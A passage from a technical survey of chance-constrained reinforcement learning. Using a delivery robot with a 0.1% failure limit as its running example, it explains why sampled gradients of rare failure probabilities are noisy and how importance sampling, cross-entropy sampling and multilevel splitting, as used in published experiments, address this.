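| Chow and colleagues | Purchase cost | 5% | 50 |
| Tamar and colleagues | Tetris score | 5% and 1% | 50 and 10 |
| Li, Ruan and Geng | Collision cost | 10% and 5% | 100 and 50 |
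| Keswani and colleagues | Safety cost | 50%, with a test at 20% | 500 and 200 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Impulse size, arrival distance, thrust | 5% | 50 |

The smallest fraction, 1%, is still ten times the robot's limit and comes from a game where the tail measure was the objective, not a constraint.

A designer could train on a larger tail and add a safety margin. If scores have an exponential tail with an average excess of 5 cm, the 99.9% quantile lies 5 × ln 50, or about 20 cm, beyond the 95% quantile. Requiring the 95% quantile to stay 20 cm short of the kerb would then give p = 0.001, and the 5% tail used for training would contain fifty times as many episodes as the 0.1% tail.

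This works only if the rarest failures are more extreme versions of common near misses. Suppose that in 0.2% of deliveries a cyclist forces the robot 50 cm into the road. The policy then fails at twice the permitted rate, but the 95% quantile barely changes. The average of the worst 5% rises by only about 3 cm, and slightly more clearance in the other deliveries can offset that.

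## Why sampled gradients of a small failure probability are noisy

If the rarest failures are not extreme versions of common near misses, an algorithm has to learn about them from the failures themselves. To do that, it needs the gradient of the failure probability p, which describes how p would change with a small change in each of the parameters θ. The formula for this gradient is short, but the gradient is difficult to estimate from simulated episodes when only one in a thousand fails.

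### The score-function gradient

Let F be 1 if an episode fails and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is the sum of F over all possible episodes, each weighted by its probability:

p = Σ P(episode) × F(episode)

F jumps between 0 and 1, so its own derivative is no help. But θ does not affect whether a given sequence of states and actions counts as a failure, only how likely that sequence is. The algorithm therefore only has to differentiate P(episode). Since ∇P = P × ∇ log P,

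∇p = E[ F × ∇ log P(episode) ]

P(episode) is a product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability π(Aₜ|Sₜ) of each action, and the environment's probability of each next state. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and every term that does not depend on θ drops out. For the delivery robot this leaves

u = ∇ log π(A₀|S₀) + ∇ log π(A₁|S₁) + … + ∇ log π(A₉₈|S₉₈)

∇p = E[ F × u ]

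The last action, A₉₉, is missing because it cannot affect any state in the delivery. Statisticians call u the score, which is where the name "score-function gradient" comes from. This score is unrelated to the severity score Z.

The algorithm estimates ∇p by simulating N episodes and averaging F × u. In *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022) derived the formula for a joint constraint by working through the episode one step at a time. They state it for the probability of staying safe, with 1 − F in place of F.

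### Why the whole episode counts

The ordinary policy gradient for the return weights each action by the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. An action at step 60 cannot change the rewards of the first 59 steps, so leaving them out removes noise without adding bias.

The probability of staying safe does not split up in this way. An episode is safe only if every step is safe, so 1 − F is a product of 100 factors, and a single unsafe step makes it zero. Chen and colleagues point out that the weight on each action therefore depends on the whole episode. For example, the action at step 60 is also weighted by what happened in steps 0 to 59.

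When the weight is F, the algorithm can drop the terms for actions taken once the robot has failed. Suppose the robot first enters the road at step 30. From then on F is 1 whatever the robot does, so the terms for later actions average to zero and add only noise, and the algorithm can keep just those for A₀ to A₂₉. An ordinary policy-gradient method does this automatically if its cost is the first-failure cost.

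### Two estimators

Chen and colleagues propose two ways to estimate the gradient of the safety probability 1 − p. Both are easy to express using the bit bₜ, which is 1 if the episode has been safe up to step t and 0 otherwise.

The first estimator uses the outcome of the whole episode:

b₉₉ × u

The sampled gradient is zero for every unsafe episode. According to the 2022 paper, this slows convergence because the policy learns about safety only from episodes that are safe throughout.

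The second estimator uses a learned probability of staying safe. Let Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) be the probability that all steps after t are safe, given the current state and action. The estimator is the sum over t of

bₜ × Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) × ∇ log π(Aₜ|Sₜ)

A delivery that fails at step 60 now contributes through its first 60 actions. This estimator also gives different weights to actions with different Q values, even in deliveries that succeed. For example, steering towards the kerb might have Q = 0.990 and steering away Q = 0.999. The first estimator gives both actions a weight of 1 unless the delivery fails.

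### What the variance theorem leaves out

Chen and colleagues prove that the second estimator's weights, summed over the episode, have no more variance than the first estimator's, because Q replaces a random outcome with its average, and averaging cannot add variance. The proof does not cover the full estimators, which multiply each weight by ∇ log π. They acknowledge that their claim of lower variance for this product is only an intuition.

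The intuition can be wrong even if Q is exact. Suppose a robot makes two decisions per episode, each time steering towards the road or away from it with equal probability. It fails only if it steers towards the road both times. A single parameter θ controls both decisions, scaled so that ∇ log π is +1 for "towards" and −1 for "away". The four possible episodes are equally likely.

| Decisions | First estimator | Second estimator, exact Q |
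|---|---|---|
| Away, away | −2 | −2 |
| Away, towards | 0 | 0 |
| Towards, away | 0 | −0.5 |
| Towards, towards (failure) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Variance | 0.75 | 0.875 |

Both estimators are correct on average, but the second has the higher variance.

When the limit is strict, the theorem also concerns only a small part of the noise. With p = 0.001, the first estimator's weight equals 1 in 99.9% of deliveries, so it hardly varies, and nearly all of the noise comes from u.

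### How many episodes an estimate of p needs

Even estimating p, which is simpler than estimating its gradient, takes many episodes. Suppose the robot's failure probability is exactly at its limit of 0.001. A batch of 1,000 deliveries contains one failure on average, but 37% of batches contain none (0.999^1000), 37% contain one, and 26% contain two or more. These batches give estimates of p of 0, 0.001, and at least 0.002, respectively.

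The standard error of the estimate, relative to p, is

√( (1 − p) / (pN) )

For N = 1,000 this is 100%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100,000 deliveries, or 10 million simulated steps. The estimate applies only to the current policy, so the algorithm needs new episodes after a substantial update to θ.

Estimating how far the policy is below its limit is harder still. If p = 0.0008, that margin is only 0.0002, a quarter of p, so the same absolute error is four times as large relative to the margin as relative to p. Measuring the margin to within 10% would take about 2 million deliveries.

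### Weighting by failures instead of safe episodes

Neither of Chen and colleagues' formulas subtracts a constant, called a baseline, from the weight to reduce noise. Subtracting one causes no bias. The probabilities of all episodes always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, which means u averages to zero over all episodes.

Subtracting a baseline of 1 changes the first estimator's weight from 1 − F to −F, so the 99.9% of deliveries that were safe contribute nothing. If u is about as large in failed deliveries as in safe ones, the variance falls from roughly 0.999 to 0.001 times the average of |u|², a factor of about 1/p, or 1,000. The reduction is smaller if the robot mostly fails after unusually large random actions, because u is then larger in the failures.

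No other constant does much better. The best one makes the weight p − F, which reduces the variance by only another 0.1%.

The baseline does not solve the problem, though, because the gradient shrinks along with p. Since F is 1 only in failed episodes,

∇p = p × (average of u in failed episodes)

With failure weighting, the standard deviation of the estimate is proportional to √(p/N). The gradient is proportional to p, so the relative error is proportional to 1/√(Np). Without the baseline, the relative error is proportional to 1/(p√N). The errors below are for p = 0.001 in the best case for failure weighting, where u is identical in every failed delivery. They again assume that u is about as large in safe deliveries as in failed ones.

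| Deliveries in the batch | Relative error, weighted by safe episodes | Relative error, weighted by failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3,200% | 100% |
| 100,000 | about 320% | 10% |
| 100,000,000 | 10% | 0.3% |

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, give an exact formula for failure weighting. The relative variance, which is the square of the relative error, is

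R/(pN) − 1/N

where R is the average of |u|² in failed episodes divided by the squared length of the average u in failed episodes. R is never below 1, so the relative variance is at least (1 − p)/(pN) for every policy. They call the number of episodes that contribute to an estimate its effective sample size. Here it averages pN, the expected number of failures.

How far R exceeds 1 depends on what causes the failures. If the robot enters the road because its own random steering drifted that way, the failed deliveries have similar values of u and R is close to 1. If a swerving cyclist causes most of the failures, the robot's actions in failed deliveries are much like its actions in other deliveries. Suppose the policy has one parameter and, in failed deliveries, u has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. Then R is 1.09/0.09, or about 12, and reducing the error to 10% takes 1.2 million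 deliveries instead of 100,000. A neural network has many parameters, and each one can add noise to u.

The relative error also grows as training lowers the failure probability p. At p = 0.2, a batch of 1,000 deliveries contains about 200 failures, and the best possible relative error is 6%. At p = 0.001, a batch of the same size contains about one failure, and the best possible relative error is 100%.

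### What the optimizer sees

Training batches are often much smaller than 1,000 episodes. Tangri and Calliess collected between 1,000 and 2,500 steps per batch. For the delivery robot, 2,000 steps are 20 deliveries. At p = 0.001, 98% of such batches contain no failure.

In those batches the failure-weighted estimate is zero, so the update depends on the return alone. If driving closer to the kerb is faster, the policy drifts towards the kerb for about 50 updates in a row. When a delivery then fails, its u enters the average with a weight of 1/20 instead of the true gradient's 1/1,000, so the correction is at least 50 times too large on average. The correction's direction comes from the actions of that single delivery, most of which may have had nothing to do with the failure.

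Without the baseline, the estimate in a failure-free batch is the average of u over 20 safe deliveries. This average is almost pure noise, but the optimizer applies it in the same way as a real safety signal.

Small batches can work if the learning rate is low enough that the policy barely changes from one batch to the next. If it barely changes over 5,000 batches of 20 deliveries, the updates add up to roughly what one batch of 100,000 would have given, but training is slow.

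Gradient clipping, a common safeguard against large updates, can introduce bias, however. It shortens any gradient above a maximum length, which Tangri and Calliess list as 0.5 among the settings shared by all their methods. Suppose the safety part of the gradient should have a length of 0.1. In batches of 20, it has length 5 in about one update in 50 and is zero in the rest. Clipping reduces the 5 to 0.5, so the average safety gradient is only 0.01, a tenth of what it should be. The return gradient is present in every batch and rarely clipped, so clipping shifts the balance towards return.

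### Why a learned safety estimate is weakest near failures

An accurate Q would help a lot. Suppose the robot fails only when it meets a cyclist, which happens in 10% of deliveries. It passes on the road side or the wall side equally often, and fails in 1.5% of road-side passes and 0.5% of wall-side passes, so p = 0.001. In 1,000 deliveries, an exact Q would give the optimizer useful information in all 100 encounters, while counting failures would give it only one useful episode.

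But the network has to learn those two percentages from the same failures. A batch of 1,000 deliveries has about 50 passes on each side, with an average of 0.75 failures on the road side and 0.25 on the wall side. It takes about 16,000 deliveries for the expected difference between the two failure rates to reach even two standard errors. The network can reuse old deliveries, which a plain policy gradient cannot, but they become misleading as the policy changes.

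Until the network has seen enough failures, it tends to overestimate safety. Training usually minimizes the squared difference between Q and the observed outcome. A network that outputs Q = 1 everywhere has an average squared error of no more than 0.001, so it looks almost perfect. If the data contains no failures, Q = 1 is the best possible fit, and the estimated safety gradient then averages to zero. With a few failures in the data, a smooth network still tends to pull its estimates for the rare dangerous states towards those for the many safe states nearby, so it overestimates safety in exactly the situations where the choice of action matters. A safer policy also visits those situations less often, so the network gets less new data about them.

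One remedy is to build in knowledge of where failure is likely. In their navigation experiment, Chen and colleagues modeled Q with an S-shaped curve instead of a general network. The curve rises from 0 to 1 with the distance to the nearest obstacle, and they learned only its position and steepness. Fitting these two numbers takes far fewer failures than training a network. However, the curve ignores the time remaining. It also can only help if the distance is measured after the action, because a weight that depends on the state alone multiplies every action's term equally, and the result averages to zero.

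### Early experiments

The 2022 paper tested the first estimator on a point moving across a 10 × 10 map with five round obstacles. The algorithm used a fixed penalty λ, with values from 0.5 to 14, instead of a stated failure limit. As expected, a larger λ gave safer policies with lower returns. One policy learned to reach the goal after 40,000 episodes, but the slowest needed 2 million.

In 2023 Chen and colleagues repeated the task with a failure limit of 5% and an adjustable λ, updating the policy after every episode. Over 250,000 episodes and five runs, both estimators reached 95% safety and about the same return, but the second reached them faster and varied less between runs. Each result is an average over all training up to that point, which smooths out the fluctuations of individual policies.

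The final values of λ suggest that the learned estimate was biased. λ settled at about 20 with the first estimator and about 10 with the second. If λ measures the return gained per unit increase in the failure limit, two methods that reach the same solution should give the same value. The S-shaped curve may have exaggerated the effect of actions on safety by a factor of two, so that half the penalty was enough. The two methods may also have found different policies.

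For the lunar lander, with its 95% target, the full comparison includes training without a constraint:

| Training method | Landings below the speed limit throughout |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Expected-cost constraint | 89.0% |
| Chance constraint, first estimator | 93.3% |
| Chance constraint, second estimator | 95.3% |

Each figure averages ten trained policies with 200 test landings each, so the sampling error from the landings alone is about half a percentage point. The first estimator therefore missed the 95% target, while the second estimator's figure is indistinguishable from it. The second estimator's results also varied least between runs, and its return was close to that of the unconstrained policy.

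The last test used two navigation tasks from Safety Gym, with ten trained policies per method and five evaluations of each policy. The unconstrained and expected-cost methods were versions of DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm.

| Task | Method | Return | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | No constraint | 14.79 ± 5.15 | 80.59 ± 14.00% |
| PointGoal1 | Expected cost | 5.63 ± 5.90 | 89.39 ± 14.43% |
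| PointGoal1 | Second estimator | 6.76 ± 6.08 | 94.30 ± 5.34% |
| CarGoal1 | No constraint | 17.65 ± 2.93 | 79.88 ± 39.94% |
| CarGoal1 | Expected cost | 7.85 ± 7.42 | 89.38 ± 29.81% |
| CarGoal1 | Second estimator | 14.62 ± 2.32 | 99.06 ± 2.02% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that their method gives the best trade-off between return and safety. In PointGoal1, its return differs from the expected-cost method's by far less than the spread. The CarGoal1 result looks stronger, but the safety averages of the other two methods depend on a few bad scores. If the spreads are standard deviations, the unconstrained method's 39.94 is almost the largest possible for an average of 79.88, so about four-fifths of its scores were close to 100% and one-fifth close to 0%. For the expected-cost method, about one score in ten was close to 0%. With only ten policies per method, that could be two bad training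 runs for the unconstrained method and one for the expected-cost method.

### Evidence at stricter limits and larger scale

Tangri and Calliess tested two methods with a failure limit of 2% on three tasks, with 30 training runs per method. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery. In PointGoal, an agent navigates around hazards, and in IcyLake, it crosses a 4 × 4 grid with icy tiles. An episode fails if its total cost exceeds a threshold. The first method was constrained policy optimization with a pass/fail cost, which constrains the failure probability p directly. The second was their own, which uses Cantelli's inequality to bound p from the average and variance of the total cost.

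| Task | Direct constraint: p, runs within limit, return | Cantelli bound: p, runs within limit, return |
|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 0.030, 0%, 203 | 0.002, 100%, 81 |
| PointGoal | 0.060, 0%, 12.1 | 0.011, 87%, 4.0 |
| IcyLake | 0.041, 7%, 0.96 | 0.016, 87%, 0.67 |

The direct constraint almost never met the 2% limit, even though that limit is twenty times looser than the robot's. Noise alone is unlikely to explain this, because it would scatter the runs on both sides of 2%. In EcoAnt, all 30 runs ended above the limit and close to 3.0%, which suggests a systematic error. One possibility is that the learned cost estimate understates rare failures, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

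Tangri and Calliess also measured the noise in IcyLake. The relative variance of the direct constraint and of a CVaR constraint rose as the limit became stricter, while that of the Cantelli bound stayed flat. All three methods used learned estimates of future cost, so these estimates did not remove the effect.

The Cantelli bound is less noisy because every episode with a nonzero cost contributes to the average and variance. It therefore has no advantage when the only cost is the failure itself. It is also very conservative at strict limits, because it requires the average to lie √(1/δ − 1) standard deviations inside the threshold, which is 7 at δ = 0.02 and 31.6 at δ = 0.001. If the robot's distance from the kerb has a standard deviation of 10 cm, the robot would have to keep an average clearance of 3.16 m at δ = 0.001, although 31 cm would be enough if the distance were normally distributed.

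Assuming a normal distribution does not solve this problem. With the average and variance that the trained EcoAnt policies reached, a normal distribution would give a failure probability about two million times lower than the measured rate.

In a test by Lu and Yi, a gradient method designed to reduce noise used 168 million episodes over 250,000 updates. The problem has eight decision states and a failure limit of 0.13, and the policy has eight parameters, one for the probability of a risky action in each state. Every 20 updates, the algorithm estimates the gradient from 2,048 independent groups of three episodes. In between, it uses 128 groups per update to estimate only how the gradient has changed, which is less noisy than estimating the whole gradient again.

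The final policy had a failure probability of 0.128 and a return of 4.36, compared with 4.51 for the best randomized policy found by numerical search. At a failure probability of 0.13, a set of 2,048 episodes contains about 266 failures. At 0.001, it would contain about two. Keeping the same number of failures per set throughout training would take 130 times as many episodes, or about 22 billion in total.

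### Failure limits in published experiments

The last column gives the number of episodes needed to estimate p to within 10% at the strictest limit in the row. At the robot's limit, that number is 99,900.

| Work | Task | Failure limit | Multiple of 0.001 | Episodes for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Yi | Power-grid storage | 0.15 | 150 | 570 |
| Lu and Yi | Eight-state test problem | 0.13 | 130 | 670 |
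| Geibel and Wysotzki | Grid problem | 0.13 | 130 | 670 |
| Li, Ruan and Geng | Navigation | 0.10 and 0.05 | 100 and 50 | 1,900 |
| Chen and colleagues | Navigation, lunar lander | 0.05 | 50 | 1,900 |
| Tangri and Calliess | EcoAnt, PointGoal, IcyLake | 0.02 | 20 | 4,900 |
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues | Bioreactor | 0.05 and 0.01 | 50 and 10 | 9,900 |
| Ono and colleagues | Mars landing, known model | 0.01 to 0.0001 | 10 to 0.1 | None: p is computed |

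The strictest limit in the table for a policy trained on sampled episodes is 0.01, ten times the robot's limit. The method that met it adjusted safety margins instead of following the gradient of p. Among the methods that followed a sampled gradient of p, the strictest limit is 0.02, and nearly all of those runs exceeded it. Only Ono and colleagues worked at 0.001 and below, and they had a known model, so they did not have to wait for rare failures to occur.

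## Making rare failures appear more often in training

In a simulator, the designer can make rare failures more frequent by creating dangerous conditions, such as ice on the pavement, far more often than they occur in reality. The designer then gives those episodes less weight to compensate. This is importance sampling over the conditions of an episode.

Suppose ice covers the pavement in 1% of deliveries. The robot fails in 10% of icy deliveries and never on dry pavement, so p = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Now let the simulator make half of all deliveries icy. Each delivery gets a weight w, the true probability of its conditions divided by their probability in the simulator:

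- Icy: w = 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02
- Dry: w = 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98

The estimate of p is the average of w × F, where F is 1 for a failed delivery and 0 otherwise. It is unbiased, because 5% of the simulated deliveries fail, each counts as 0.02, and 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The variance per delivery is

plain sampling: 0.001 × 1² − 0.001² = 0.000999

half icy: 0.05 × 0.02² − 0.001² = 0.000019

This is about 53 times smaller. An estimate of p to within 10% takes 1,900 deliveries instead of 99,900.

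The same weights correct the gradient, which becomes the average of w × F × u. The weight w depends only on the probabilities of the conditions, because the policy and the rest of the simulation are unchanged and their probabilities cancel. In batches of 20 deliveries, plain sampling almost always gives a safety gradient of zero and occasionally one that is far too large. With half the deliveries icy, a batch contains one failure on average, and each failure has a weight of 0.02/20, or 1/1,000, in the gradient. A typical safety gradient is then about the right size, so gradient clipping no longer removes most of it.

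Importance sampling makes the return estimate less precise. The ten icy deliveries in a batch have a combined weight of only 0.2 out of 20, so nearly all the information about return comes from the other ten. Importance sampling also doesn't make an individual failure more informative, so the algorithm may still need many failures to find out which actions to change.

### How often to draw each condition

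P(x) is the true probability of condition x, q(x) is its probability in the simulator, and f(x) is the policy's failure probability under that condition. The variance per delivery is the sum of P(x)² × f(x) / q(x) over all conditions, minus p². Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) show in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that this variance is smallest when q(x) is proportional to P(x) × √f(x).

If only ice causes failures, this rule makes every delivery icy. But if the robot also fails once in 100,000 dry deliveries, the rule makes almost exactly half of the deliveries icy, which reduces the variance 26-fold. Making 99% of deliveries icy, to match the share of failures that ice causes, would reduce the variance by only 2%, because each dry failure would have a weight of 99.

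For training, the gradient matters more than p itself. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal q(x) as proportional to P(x) times the length of the gradient under condition x. Conditions in which the robot fails whatever it does should therefore get no extra samples, because their gradient is zero even though their f(x) is the highest.

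Neither quantity is known in advance, so the algorithm has to learn the sampling distribution. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) adapted only the rate at which a rare event occurs in training. The agent cannot influence the event, and its true probability is known. Their algorithm starts by triggering the event half the time. It tracks what share of the expected return comes from the event rather than from normal operation, and sets the rate to that share.

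On random problems in which the rare event had a probability of 0.001 per step, the algorithm estimated the value of the starting state more accurately than an ordinary learning algorithm given 2,300 times as many steps. In a simulated telecommunications network, each link failed about once in 1,460 days, and the algorithm raised the rate to about once in 54 days. The algorithm evaluated a fixed policy but did not improve it.

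Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, learned the policy and the sampling distribution together. After each simulated episode, their algorithm makes two updates:

1. Update the policy with the weighted gradient.
2. Adjust the sampling distribution to reduce the variance of that gradient.

One test was a version of mountain car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted and all penalties were 1,000 times larger. The algorithm learned to draw this event about 80% of the time when the policy could observe it, and about 90% when it could not. Over 48 runs, an ordinary policy gradient learned to handle normal episodes but made almost no progress on the average penalty, which the rare event dominated. The test used a very large penalty instead of a failure limit, but a large λ in constrained training has a similar effect.

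### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method finds a sampling distribution by moving towards danger in stages. It needs a severity score, because in the early stages there may be no failures to learn from. Suppose a crosswind, measured in standard deviations from its average, follows a normal distribution and pushes the robot into the road whenever it exceeds 3.09, so that p = 0.001. The method then works as follows:

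1. Simulate a batch of deliveries with the current wind distribution.
2. Select the worst 20% by severity score, or all the failures if they make up more than 20%.
3. Move the average wind to the weighted average of the selected deliveries, using importance weights.
4. Repeat until the sampler reaches the failures.

With large batches and a fixed spread, three updates move the average wind from 0 to 1.40, then 2.59, then 3.37, and the share of simulated deliveries that fail rises from 0.1% to 61%. The method's name comes from step 3, which minimizes the cross-entropy between the sampler and the true distribution of conditions in the selected tail.

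The gains are smaller in realistic simulators. The method in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as plain sampling.

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) adapted the cross-entropy method for training under CVaR, where the tail shifts as the policy changes. They draw 20% of each batch from the original distribution, use those episodes to re-estimate where the tail begins, and refit the sampler after every batch. They prove that sampling exactly from the worst fraction α would reduce the variance of the gradient by a factor of at least 1/α. Real samplers achieve less because they control only some of the randomness and can represent only certain distributions.

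In the driving test, a car had to follow an erratic leader for 30 seconds without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leader chose one of five actions, with a 0.2% chance of an emergency brake. The sampler controlled these five probabilities, and the objective was the average return over the worst 1% of episodes (CVaR). The method reduced the cost in those episodes by 28% compared with the baselines and avoided the rare accidents of a policy trained on the average return over all episodes. Standard CVaR training produced a worse CVaR than that policy.

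A maze experiment shows that better sampling is not always enough. The short path passed a guard who was present in 20% of episodes and deducted an average of 32 points, while the long path was safe. In standard CVaR training, up to half of the episodes took the long path, but none was ever among the worst 5%, which are the only episodes used to compute the gradient. The agent therefore learned to avoid the guard but not to reach the goal. Greenberg and colleagues fixed this by training on all episodes at first and gradually narrowing to the worst 5%. Neither this change nor the sampler worked alone.

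They also clip the importance weights to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability, which could cause a serious error when enforcing a failure limit. In the ice example, clipping would raise the weight of an icy delivery from 0.02 to 0.2, so the estimate of p would be 0.01 instead of 0.001. An algorithm that compares this estimate with δ would then make the robot far too cautious.

### Multilevel splitting

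Multilevel splitting restarts simulations from dangerous moments instead of changing the conditions. *Safe Start* (2026) lists it with importance sampling as an established way to reduce variance. Suppose one delivery in ten comes within 30 cm of the road, one in ten of those comes within 10 cm, and one in ten of those enters it. The product is p = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the algorithm estimates each factor separately:

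1. Simulate 1,000 deliveries and save the full state of the simulator whenever one first comes within 30 cm. About 100 do.
2. Start 1,000 new runs from these saved states, with fresh randomness, and save those that come within 10 cm.
3. Start 1,000 more from the new saved states and count how many enter the road.
4. Multiply the three fractions.

The last stage has about 100 failures. If the runs were independent, the relative error would be about 16%, and plain sampling would need about 37,000 complete deliveries to match it. In practice the error is larger, because runs from the same saved state share a history, including their early actions. The 100 failures therefore contain fewer than 100 independent examples of how those actions affected safety.

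Splitting requires a simulator that can restart from a saved state and a measure of danger that rises before the failure, but it does not require the probability of ice or wind. The intermediate levels of danger give no warning when a cyclist suddenly forces the robot from the middle of the pavement into the road, and there may be no such levels when the robot hands over the wrong parcel.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

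Uesato and colleagues expected the cross-entropy method and subset simulation, a form of splitting, to work poorly with the pass/fail signal they used. After about 300,000 training episodes, their simulated humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes, which was too rare to train a predictor from its own failures. But earlier versions had fallen much more often, and the training records already showed when they fell.

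Their method has three steps:

1. Record the starting condition, the stage of training and the outcome of each training episode.
2. Train a network to predict the failure probability f(x) from the starting condition x and the stage of training.
3. Test the final agent by drawing conditions from their true distribution and keeping each with probability √f(x). Weight the outcomes to correct for this selection.

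The predictor only has to be right about which conditions are more dangerous than others, so its estimates of how often the final agent fails can be badly wrong. If it overestimates every f(x) by the same factor, the distribution of selected conditions stays the same and the error cancels in the weights.

| Test | Task | Episodes with plain sampling | Episodes with the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
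| Find one failure | Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Find one failure | Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
| Estimate p within a factor of 3 | Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Estimate p within a factor of 3 | Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents, and the figures for estimating p are at 95% confidence. The median driving agent crashed about once in 1,000 episodes, the same rate as the delivery robot's limit.

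The gains are much smaller for estimating p, because a search needs only one failure of any kind, while an estimate has to cover every important kind. A constrained training algorithm needs p and its gradient, so the 14-fold and 34-fold reductions better indicate how much it could gain. Uesato and colleagues used the predictor only to test agents and choose between them. Of the 50 versions of the humanoid they compared, 36 never failed under plain sampling, so they could not rank those 36 that way. Using the predictor, they chose a version more than three times as reliable as the one plain sampling would have selected.

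The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in similar ways. An early version of a delivery robot might fail mostly because it steers badly, and a later version because low sun blinds its camera. A predictor trained on the early failures would then select the wrong situations for testing.

### Failure modes that the sampler misses

Suppose low sun occurs in 0.1% of deliveries and always causes a failure. Together with failures from ice, this makes p = 0.002. A sampler that has learned only about ice might draw low sun once in 100,000 deliveries, so each low-sun delivery it draws gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.00001 = 100.

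In a batch of 1,000, there is a 99% chance that low sun never appears. The estimate is then about 0.001, half the true value, with an apparent error of only 14%. In the remaining 1% of batches, a single failure adds 0.1 to the estimate. The method is still unbiased, but almost every batch makes the policy appear to meet the limit. Checking whether a few importance weights dominate the batch, as is usual, misses the problem because the large weight is absent. Clipping weights at 5 makes the estimate worse, since low sun would then add only 0.00005 to it on average.

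A common safeguard is a defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share of episodes from the true distribution. If that share is 20% and the weights are calculated for the mixture as a whole, no weight can exceed 5. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a bound to give guarantees from a finite number of samples. But low sun would still appear in only about 0.02% of deliveries, and it would take about 15,000 deliveries to have a 95% chance of seeing it, five times as many as with plain sampling. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, similarly constrain their sampler to have finite variance, and warn that finite variance alone does not make an estimate stable with a fixed number of samples.

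Large weights also arise when the simulator changes something at every step, because the weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its steps. If a gust of wind has a 1% chance at each of the robot's 100 steps and the sampler raises it to 10%, the weights become so uneven that 10,000 deliveries estimate the average return only about as precisely as two deliveries sampled at the original 1% chance. If the sampler raises the chance to 2% instead, they are equivalent to about 6,000. It is safer to change a few conditions that are fixed for the whole episode, or to intervene at only a few steps.

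The same problem affects sampling over the agent's own actions, which is necessary when failures come from the agent's random choices rather than its surroundings. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's weights to make a chosen event more likely in its outputs, while limiting how unstable the estimate of that event's probability becomes. They tested this on more than 300 kinds of event, some with a probability of one in a billion. They aimed to measure these probabilities, not to train a safer policy.

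### When the policy or the simulator is wrong for the sampler

As the robot learns to handle ice, other causes make up more of its failures. A sampler that still makes half the deliveries icy remains unbiased, because the weights depend on the conditions and not on the policy, but it wastes half of every batch. Greenberg and colleagues draw some episodes from the original distribution, which helps the sampler detect such changes. In their maze, once the agent avoided the guard, it no longer affected the outcome, and the sampler drifted back to the original conditions.

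Training can also create new failures. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), training against one failure can later reveal another side of the same problem or an entirely new one. Henry Liu, who directs the university's test facility for driverless cars, calls this the "seesaw problem".

Importance sampling also requires the true probabilities of the conditions. If ice occurs in 2% of deliveries rather than 1%, p is 0.002, and no number of simulated deliveries will reveal the error. Frank and colleagues thought that learning the true probability of a rare event from data might be difficult in practice. Weather records could supply the frequency of ice, but no comparable record exists of how often a cyclist swerves towards a delivery robot on a particular street.

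### Failure rates reached in training

He and colleagues used risk-guided sampling to train policies and achieved a failure rate below 0.001 in one task. Their method works in rounds:

1. Run the current policy and train a network to score how likely each situation is to end in failure.
2. Collect new training data mostly from situations with high scores, with some drawn uniformly.
3. Resample the data using weights P/q, so that the mix roughly matches the original frequencies.
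4. Train a specialist policy on it, and use the risk score to decide when the specialist should take over from the original policy.

The comparison below is with a specialist trained on randomly collected data that also takes over according to a risk score.

| Task | Original policy | Random data | Risk-guided data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot on rough terrain (Go2) | 0.0358% | 0.0338% | 0.0147% |
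| Manipulation under random forces (ManiSkill) | 5.84% | 3.27% | 2.08% |
| Learning from demonstrations (LIBERO) | 1.87% | 1.68% | 1.40% |
| Two-armed manipulation (RoboTwin) | 14.40% | 14.00% | 13.30% |
| Real robot arm picking up a banana | 11.15% | 8.53% | 3.72% |

The Go2 policy's failure rate was already well below 0.1% before this training. Six rounds reduced it from 0.0358% to 0.0243%, and the rest of the improvement came from letting the specialist take over more often. The two training methods also used different settings and amounts of data, so the difference between their results cannot all be credited to the sampling. The result for the real arm comes from 50 weighted trials, which contain about as much information as 12 ordinary ones.

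None of these policies was trained under a stated failure limit. The weights correct for how often each situation was selected, but He et al. also filter the data and add other terms to the training objective, so their update is not an unbiased estimate of the gradient of p. Resampling also cannot restore situations the sampler never selected.

Research on driverless cars uses similar ideas. Liu's group trained on near misses as well as crashes, since near misses occur about a thousand times more often in simulation, and improved safety performance at the test facility by 90%. That is a relative figure, so it does not show whether a policy would meet the delivery robot's limit of 0.001. In *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), driving policies trained on replayed scenarios crashed in 18.65% of test episodes. Training on deliberately dangerous scenarios reduced this to 15.95%, and requiring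 those scenarios to be solvable reduced it to 14.79%, which is still almost 150 times the robot's limit.

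## Updating a policy while holding it to the failure limit

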